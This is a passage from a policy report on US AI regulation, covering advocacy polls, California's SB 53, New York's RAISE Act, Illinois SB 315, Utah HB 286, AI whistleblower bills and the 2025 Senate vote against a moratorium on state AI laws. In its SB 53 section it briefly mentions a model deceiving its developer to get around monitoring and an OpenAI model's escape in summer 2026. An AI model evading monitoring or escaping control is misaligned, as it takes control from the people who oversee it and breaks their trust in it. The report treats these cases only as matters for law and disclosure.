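The draft's sponsors would not have accepted the word "weaken", since they wanted to replace some state rules with federal ones. Voters in Trahan's district also heard about "Big Tech executives funding President Trump's ballroom", and 51 percent had serious concerns about her supporting policies those executives liked. That result was likely to worry a Democrat, but it was weak evidence of what her constituents thought of the draft.

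Advocates also use polls to press party leaders. In November 2025, Demand Progress released a poll in which 57 percent of Democratic voters said they would think less of Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leaders in the House and Senate, if the two supported preemption.

### Popular and unimportant

Surveys by organizations with no stake in AI bills confirm that most people want regulation. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) reports an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new rules for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (Rasmussen Reports, September 2026) reports that nearly two thirds of respondents wanted government regulation.

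*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm. Cygnal's founder said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, the same voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

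These results are compatible. A poll question about support raises the topic of AI and lets respondents give an opinion without weighing it against other issues. In an election, they have one vote for everything they care about. Suppose that 100,000 people vote in a district and 70,000 of them want AI regulated. If 1 percent of voters choose a candidate because of AI, a member who opposes regulation risks at most 1,000 votes, and some of those voters would not have supported that member anyway. That could decide a very close race, but most members' races aren't that close.

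Asking for a single main reason may understate AI's importance, since some of the concern about it may be counted under jobs. But AI did not come first even when people could name several worries. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Family Studies in which 38 percent of parents worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects. About the same share worried about the country's political direction, while 51 percent worried about children's health.

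Advocacy groups try to get around this problem by asking whether a candidate's position would make people less likely to support the candidate. The answers can look alarming to a politician, but the question tells respondents about one position and nothing else, and in a real campaign many voters would never hear of it. AIPI's 2024 survey let people say that their state representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, and 47 percent did. Another 38 percent said they would be more likely to vote for the representative, and 16 percent said they would be more likely to vote against.

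Toscano and Stone used a better method, asking each of roughly 6,200 respondents to consider one candidate from one party with one randomly chosen position on AI. Voters in both parties liked candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Support for federal preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, even among Republican voters, but not in other states. The experiment can't show how many people would change their votes, and Toscano and Stone advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt".

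### What legislators do with public opinion

Politicians often don't know what their constituents think, so they could in principle learn something new from a poll. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) uses 3,765 surveys of state legislators and candidates from 2012 and 2014. The politicians estimated support in their districts for policies on nine issues, and Broockman and Skovron compared these guesses with estimates from a large survey of the public. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than the constituents actually were. On gun control, the error exceeded 20 percentage points. Republicans made the largest errors.

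Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians had formed their impressions of public opinion from the people who contacted them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member, and especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. The study didn't cover AI, and legislators may not misjudge opinion on AI in the same direction. But if contact shapes their impressions, legislators who hear from technology companies every week and from worried voters twice a year may underestimate the demand for regulation.

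Aides and lobbyists probably have the same weakness. On a Niskanen Center podcast, Alexander Furnas describes research in which unelected officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimated how much the public agreed with them.

Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested whether learning constituents' opinions changes how legislators vote. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in summer 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

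The effect may have been larger than it looked, because legislators who received the results could have told colleagues who didn't. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2015) found evidence of this and estimated the total effect at about twice the original figure. But Coppock (2016) corrected a coding error that had affected the results, so the doubled estimate isn't safe to repeat.

A later study was much less encouraging. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11 percent opened it in the first of two experiments and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who opened it were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

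The New Mexico study measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured accuracy. The studies' methods may also explain why their results differed. In New Mexico, legislators received local figures on a decision they were about to make. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look up opinion on a range of issues, not tied to a particular vote. This difference favors advocates who bring a member one page of local polling on a bill due for a vote that week. However, the New Mexico figures came from researchers, not from a group lobbying for the bill. Legislators have good reason to trust a commissioned poll less, especially after seeing the opponents' poll.

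Legislators may also expect voters to change their minds. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who sent letters explaining their positions to constituents who disagreed. The letters moved the constituents' opinions toward the legislator's. A legislator who thinks voters have only vague opinions on AI could respond to a poll showing 60 percent opposition by trying to persuade them.

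### Has an AI poll changed anyone's position?

There is no well-documented case of a commissioned poll changing a legislator's position on AI, and some prominent attempts have failed. In California, 71 percent of Democrats in AIPI's July poll supported SB 1047. The next month, eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and he vetoed it.

In Utah, polled support was higher and the opposition came from the sponsor's own party. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* announced HB 286, a Republican's bill on AI transparency, and reported that "a staggering 90%" of the state's voters supported it. In February 2026, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*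 (2026).

The Institute for Family Studies responded with results from the more than 500 Utahns in its national survey. Its *Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards* (2026) reported that 63 percent of the state's Republicans and 68 percent of its Democrats supported the right of states to regulate AI. The survey had not asked about HB 286, but the institute predicted that the bill would be popular. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the bill had stalled by mid-March. Republican legislators had to weigh the two polls against the White House's letter, and they had no sign that voters would punish them for following the letter.

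Commissioned polls came closest to a success with the Obernolte-Trahan bill. Seven weeks after the Tech Oversight Project published its district polls, the sponsors introduced the bill with narrower preemption than in their draft. But the draft had drawn many other objections by then, and the sponsors did not credit the polls.

Polls seem more useful to legislators who have already made up their minds. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has written several of California's AI bills, told KQED that regulating AI was "polling at astronomical rates" and that "we're going to do it". Such polling helps a sponsor recruit cosponsors and reassure nervous colleagues, even if it has never changed an opponent's mind.

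Politicians may take private polls more seriously, because their own campaigns pay for them and want accurate results. Isenstadt (2026) reports in *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide* that the president's pollster advised Republican candidates to emphasize putting conditions on data centers. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, took this as a sign of mounting public resistance, but acknowledged that he hadn't seen either governor's internal polling.

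## Transparency and whistleblower bills

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 although it polled well, but a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, state Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 mainly requires AI companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and it protects some employees who report dangers. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws with many Republican votes. In Utah, a Republican's version stalled after the White House opposed it.

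### Why disclosure is easier to support

Legislators can vote for disclosure without accepting any forecast about AI. Those who worry about catastrophe and those who think such talk is overblown can both expect the companies' reports to support their view.

Disclosure also answered Newsom's stated reason for the veto, because a bill meant to collect evidence would be hard for him to reject for lack of evidence. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, he had said that rules should rest on empirical evidence and be able to change with the technology. He then appointed a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended more transparency, incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protections.

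The rules placed little burden on companies. Leading developers had already published safety policies voluntarily, and SB 53's supporters told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Eight business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still opposed the bill, but they had a harder time arguing that it would drive AI companies out of the state.

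Conservatives can see disclosure as an alternative to a powerful regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended the Utah bill, arguing that it created no new agency, did not micromanage design and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue. Jacobson and colleagues had already found Republicans fairly open to duties to inform. Progressives get information about powerful companies and new rights for workers, and two of California's main labor organizations supported SB 53.

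### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

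Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and protect their unreleased models from theft. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

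The law requires each company to follow a framework it writes itself, rather than a safety standard set by the state. It also bars companies from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. A company can also reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

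Outsiders can at least check published promises. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law and could owe millions in fines, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts on its own only if somebody is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape like the OpenAI model's in summer 2026 would probably have to qualify under the deception clause if it injured nobody. The public can't obtain the individual reports, but the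 state must publish an anonymized summary every year from January 2027.

SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. SB 53 contains none of these requirements. CalMatters' *SB 53* shows that one draft of the bill included yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. The legislature had also passed SB 1047, so the concessions mattered most in winning over the governor.

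### New York and Illinois

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her first proposal as a complete rewrite, parts of which legislative leaders then strengthened. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

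New York's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. The final version uses California's criteria instead. It also lowers the fines and omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

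New York's version differs from California's in some ways, however. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. These developers can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies, among other things, their major owners. The department can write further rules, so it may be able to add detail without waiting for another bill.

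Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that it was the first state law to require annual audits by independent outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

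| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Revenue over $500 million and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Same | Revenue over $500 million and a model trained with massive computing power |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
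| Whistleblower protection | Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks | None in the act | Employees who raise safety concerns |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

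*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors will check only whether companies comply with their own standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves.

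### Protecting employees who raise an alarm

An employee who believes an AI model is dangerous may have no legal protection for saying so. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down because of media coverage, not because the law protected him. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this lack of protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the signers were worried about dangers that no law yet prohibited.

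SB 53 partly closes this gap in California. It protects an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can act on them, but not warnings to newspapers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

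Most employees don't qualify, though. An earlier version of the bill protected any employee, but the final law covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer without those duties who discovered a danger could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but SB 53 wouldn't protect them for reporting a danger that broke no law.

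Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier to win for the employees it covers. Once they show that their report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

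Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a national version, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report violations or "AI security vulnerabilities". Grassley's original cosponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. A fourth Democrat joined later. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu would lead a House version.

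The bill appeals to its sponsors for different reasons. Grassley has championed whistleblowers for decades, usually as a check on government, and Democrats can treat the bill as a labor protection. Safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it alongside the National Whistleblower Center and the Anti-Fraud Coalition, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025). The last two groups can support it without taking a view on whether AI might escape human control.

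Broad sponsorship has not moved the bill forward. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent his bill to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Grassley's office publicized a letter from 22 groups urging that committee's chair, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, to back the bill. The office added that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages employees from going to the government. In June 2026, the bill was still in committee, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

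### How Republicans voted

Republicans in all three states voted for these laws, although some of the votes are less significant than they seem. The New York and Illinois figures below are minimums, because Democrats held too few seats to supply all the yes votes.

| Vote | Result | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate, May 2025 | 37–0 | All 10 |
| California Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | 4 of 20 |
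| New York Senate, on the amendments, January 2026 | 58–1 | At least 17 of 22 |
| Illinois House, 2026 | 110–0 | At least 32 of 40 |
| Illinois Senate, 2026 | 52–5 | At least 12 of 19 |

SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster when the California Senate passed it unanimously. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that eight senators voted no when the bill came back in September. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists only four Republicans among the Assembly's yes votes. California's Republicans seem to have supported protecting whistleblowers much more than requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

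New York's 58 to 1 vote, recorded in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, was on Hochul's softer replacement for the act she had already signed, so senators who disliked regulation also had reason to vote yes.

The Illinois vote is the best evidence of Republican support because the state's bill was the strictest of the three. Tech Jack Solutions gives the vote totals, and Dougherty reports that all five senators who voted no were Republicans. But Democrats could have passed the bill alone, so Republicans risked little by supporting it.

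### Utah's Republican bill

In Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, Representative Doug Fiefia's Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, HB 286, closely resembled SB 53. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It was stricter in some respects, because it would have protected any employee of a frontier developer and required companies to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt.

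Fiefia combined these rules with child safety requirements. Large developers with popular chatbots that minors were likely to use would have had to publish and follow a child protection plan. During the House debate, he told the story of a teenager named Adam, apparently Adam Raine, whose death he blamed on a company that had rushed out its chatbot. A House committee had approved the bill unanimously, according to Utah News Dispatch.

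According to a source who spoke to Axios, White House officials then spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and one said that Fiefia could do nothing to make it acceptable. The one-sentence memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, calls the bill "unfixable" but names no specific provision. Mintz (2026) points out that Trump's December order had hinted at sparing state child safety laws from preemption.

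Days later, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote. Utah Public Radio reports that Speaker Mike Schultz promised further study and said he understood the administration's concerns. A separate bill on companion chatbots kept advancing, which suggests the administration objected to rules for frontier developers rather than to child safety itself.

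Fiefia's bill had most of the features that are supposed to attract conservatives. A Republican wrote it, it created no new agency, and it protected children. These features were enough to win a committee vote, but not to persuade Republican leaders to defy a Republican president. After winning his June primary for a state Senate seat, Fiefia said he would keep working on AI there.

### Did narrow laws lead to stronger ones?

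On September 3, 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws published a joint appeal to AI companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) refers to the "three strongest" state laws on frontier AI without giving their titles, but the laws can be identified from the signers. Wiener wrote SB 53, Bores and Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored Illinois's SB 315.

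The five legislators asked the companies to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework." The companies would coordinate the pace of development until safety research was clearly ahead of their work on more capable models, and outsiders could verify their compliance. The legislators wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. So even the people who wrote the transparency laws don't think disclosure is enough. They still want governments to act, but they asked for a voluntary agreement because they expect AI to advance faster than legislation.

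The coalition that wrote to senators on September 16 instead asked for binding government standards, arguing that companies could not be left to write their own rules. This is the main objection to laws like SB 53, since the state has little to enforce if a company publishes a weak plan and follows it. Defenders can reply that disclosure will provide evidence for better standards later. California's legislature gave roughly this reason when it passed SB 53, writing that incident reports would help the government monitor and respond to new risks.

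Legislators have made some progress toward stronger laws. Within a year of SB 53, Illinois required the kind of audits that California and New York had dropped. In Congress, the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), though it would also have overridden state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

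But the evidence that companies must now disclose can't explain much of this, because California won't publish its first summary of incidents until 2027. Events seem to have influenced Illinois legislators more. When Pritzker signed the bill, Didech cited an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model. The existing laws did make the Illinois law easier to write, since the state could copy most of the text and add audits.

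SB 53 also limited regulation in New York by giving Hochul a ready-made, weaker substitute for the RAISE Act. Newsom had promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and AI companies have an interest in keeping other states' laws similar to it. OpenAI told Illinois senators that "aligned frameworks" in California, New York and Illinois could set a national direction. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. If another state considers binding standards, companies can now argue that these would disrupt a system that already works nationwide.

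The state laws may also have made Congress less eager to act. Leicht argued in early 2026 that congressional Democrats had little reason to hurry because they did not expect to pass a federal law stronger than SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and could block preemption, keep those two laws and wait for a better Congress. The summer's incidents then brought both parties back to the subject, and in September the senators went beyond disclosure and discussed whether companies should have to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. The narrow laws had evidently not satisfied everyone, but neither Congress nor any of the three states has yet set a binding limit on how dangerous a model may be.

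## What moved votes in Congress

California could enforce SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, only because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 less than three months earlier to reject the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Opponents of the moratorium had raised concerns about children, music, states' rights and the greed of technology companies, so almost any advocate can claim that their argument won. Despite the lopsided vote, only a few Republicans had decided the outcome.

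### From a House clause to a Senate fight

In May 2025, House Republicans put a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill that would stop states and localities from regulating AI for a decade. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments. Many House members seem not to have noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and then said she would have voted no "if I had known this was in there". According to Woolf, opposition did not grow much until after the House had passed the bill.

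Republicans were using budget reconciliation, so the Senate version needed a connection to federal spending. Senator Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) says this backfired. The revised bill offered states $500 million in new money, but opponents warned that a state that kept regulating AI could lose its share of the entire $42 billion BEAD broadband program. Cruz's office denied this. Senator Cantwell kept repeating the warning until the night of the vote, saying that supporters were "holding broadband money hostage", according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025). A Republican senator from a rural state could now oppose the moratorium to protect internet connections, even without a view on AI.

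Most of the organized Republican opposition came from state officials. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported Trump's bill and "American AI dominance" but could not accept a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* also lists 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. On June 18, Cantwell and Senator Blackburn held a joint briefing with the attorneys general of their two states, one a Democrat and one a Republican. A week later, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul asked Majority Leader Thune to drop the provision, according to PYMNTS (2025).

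### The case against fifty sets of rules

Supporters of the moratorium said that a company can't sensibly follow a different AI law in every state. Sam Altman told Cruz at a May hearing that it was hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation". Others also cited China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the provision would let American companies build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

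The argument has some force for frontier models, because a developer sells much the same model everywhere. If two states demanded incompatible safety tests, the developer would have to meet both or withdraw from one of the states. Supporters also pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, replied that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules. The number of state laws is also a poor measure of the burden. Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). A year later, it signed a letter saying the feared patchwork had not materialized. Both statements can be true because the 200 laws range from bans on deepfakes to rules for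 self-driving cars, and few impose conflicting requirements on developers.

The moratorium's biggest weakness was that it contained no national standard. Even someone who fully accepted the patchwork argument would want one federal law in place of fifty state laws, and Cruz offered none. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level".

### The deal that lasted a weekend

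Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices, and laws on children's safety. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

The exemptions had a condition. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that critics thought even an exempted law could be blocked if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued that almost any serious child-safety rule imposed such a burden. Advocacy groups attacked this as a loophole, and Cantwell's office called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium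 Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*.

Late on Monday, June 30, Blackburn withdrew. She called the language "unacceptable" because it gave states less room to protect children than the Kids Online Safety Act would, according to News From The States. She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted on it after 4 a.m. the next day, during an all-night session on the tax bill.

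### Counting the real opponents

Removing the provision required a simple majority. The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus were solidly against the provision, so they needed four of the 53 Republicans to join them. The Congressional Record shows that earlier in the same session, two Republicans had joined all 47 in voting for a motion about food stamps, which failed 49 to 51.

At least seven Republicans had taken some position against the moratorium before the vote. The other 45 Republicans who voted to remove it included Cruz, its author, so voting to remove it did not necessarily mean opposing the idea. Once four Republicans had defected, the rest had no reason to defend an unpopular clause that was going to be removed anyway.

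Some of the seven were also fighting their leaders over the rest of the bill, which the Senate passed later that day 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

| Republican senator | On the moratorium | On the whole bill |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Asked Thune to drop it, made a deal, then led the amendment to remove it | Supported it |
| Josh Hawley | Asked Thune to drop it | Voted for it |
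| Rand Paul | Asked Thune to drop it | Voted against it |
| Ron Johnson | Expected to vote against it | Objected as a fiscal hawk, then voted for it |
| Jerry Moran | Expected to vote against it | Voted for it |
| Susan Collins | Cosponsored the amendment to remove it | Voted against it |
| Lisa Murkowski | Cosponsored the amendment to remove it | Objected to cuts in food stamps and Medicaid, then voted for it |
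| Thom Tillis | Cast the only vote to keep it | Voted against it |

Blackburn, Hawley and Moran most clearly wanted the bill without the moratorium. Blackburn said so in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), where she looked forward to sending the tax cuts to Trump. Paul, Collins, Johnson and Murkowski had bigger objections to the bill, but removing the moratorium did not change what the bill did to food stamps or the deficit, so those objections don't explain why they opposed the moratorium. The objections may have made opposing it easier, since a senator already defying the leadership risks little by doing so again. Tillis voted against the bill but wanted to keep the moratorium.

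It is less certain that Blackburn's change of mind decided the outcome. Cruz said that the compromise "would have passed easily" with her support. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who was lobbying against the moratorium, recalls that everyone "realised that the votes weren't there". If Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Moran had all refused the compromise, it would have failed even with her support. But some of them might have accepted its shorter moratorium and exemptions, and the Senate never voted on it.

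### Which argument did it?

**Children and artists.** Blackburn's response to Cruz's exemptions is the closest thing to a test of what she wanted. She had fought the moratorium for weeks, but she agreed to it when he offered to protect state laws on children and performers, then withdrew her support when she decided the protection for children was too weak. This is better evidence than a speech because her position changed with the text. It also suggests that children mattered more to her than music at the end, since the deal named the ELVIS Act and she did not complain about that part. On the Senate floor, though, she defended state laws for both, listing broadcasters, podcasters and authors among the people the states protect.

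**States' rights.** This argument united the governors, and Greene called the clause "a violation of state rights". Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) gives a more practical version, in which Republican senators thought their states had useful AI laws and did not want to lose them. But Blackburn was open to overriding state laws once there was something to replace them, since she said that Congress couldn't block the states "until" it passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children and privacy. By 2026 she was writing a federal rulebook of her own.

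**Distrust of technology companies.** Hawley called the moratorium "a huge giveaway to some of the worst corporate actors out there", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Shoots Down 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations*. Blackburn said it could let Big Tech keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", adding the right's complaint about censorship to her usual causes of children and creators. The strongest evidence comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, who first proposed the moratorium in 2024. He said many Republicans' "animus surrounding Big Tech" was "the differentiating factor". He had no reason to flatter the moratorium's opponents, though he may have found it easier to blame animus than the proposal.

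**Pressure from Bannon and his allies.** Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. Davis says he also texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. After the compromise became public, Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's staff. Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that night that "these tech bros" could not go unregulated for ten years, although the deal had already cut the period to five. This pressure could explain the timing of Blackburn's reversal, but so could the letter from 130 organizations, and she credited neither.

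The threat to broadband grants gave senators a reason to object unrelated to AI, and Axios names it as one of the two main Republican complaints. It probably mattered more to senators who said little than to Blackburn or Hawley, whose public objections were about children and companies.

Blackburn did not mention catastrophic risk in her statement, and reporters quoted no other Republican senator giving it as a reason. Greene came closest to raising it when she wrote that nobody knew what AI might be able to do within a decade, but she sat in the House, which had already voted. Hawley talked about corporate giveaways in June, though he may also have had loss of control in mind, since he introduced a bill to test for it three months later.

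Concern for children and distrust of the companies are therefore the best-supported explanations, at least for Blackburn and Hawley. The two motives are hard to separate, since Blackburn worried about what companies would do to children.

### What one vote can show

Nobody can calculate from this episode how many votes each argument won. The moratorium's opponents used all these arguments on the same senators in the same few weeks, so the effect of mentioning children can't be separated from the effect of the rest. Senators also choose the reasons they give in public, and one who gave in to Bannon would rather cite parents' concerns.

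Opponents of the moratorium were able to defeat it without persuading Republicans that AI might cause a catastrophe. That warning might also have worked, but hardly anyone tried it on the senators who mattered. The arguments that defeated the moratorium might not be enough to pass a law. Four Republicans were enough to remove a clause from a budget bill, while a safety bill in that Senate would have needed at least 13 Republicans to reach 60 votes, even with every Democrat in favor.

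The child-safety argument has limits, as a comparison with Utah's HB 286 suggests. Representative Fiefia also appealed to parents, in a state where Republicans had strong reasons to defend their own laws, but his bill stalled after the White House called it unfixable. The administration was less united in June 2025. Sacks and Lutnick lobbied for the moratorium, but once it was gone the White House said only that Trump was "fully supportive" of the Senate's version of the bill. Republican senators could therefore side with parents and governors without giving up anything Trump cared much about. Utah and Washington differed in many other ways, but an argument seems to work better on Republicans when their president isn't firmly on the other side.

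### The defense bill and the executive order

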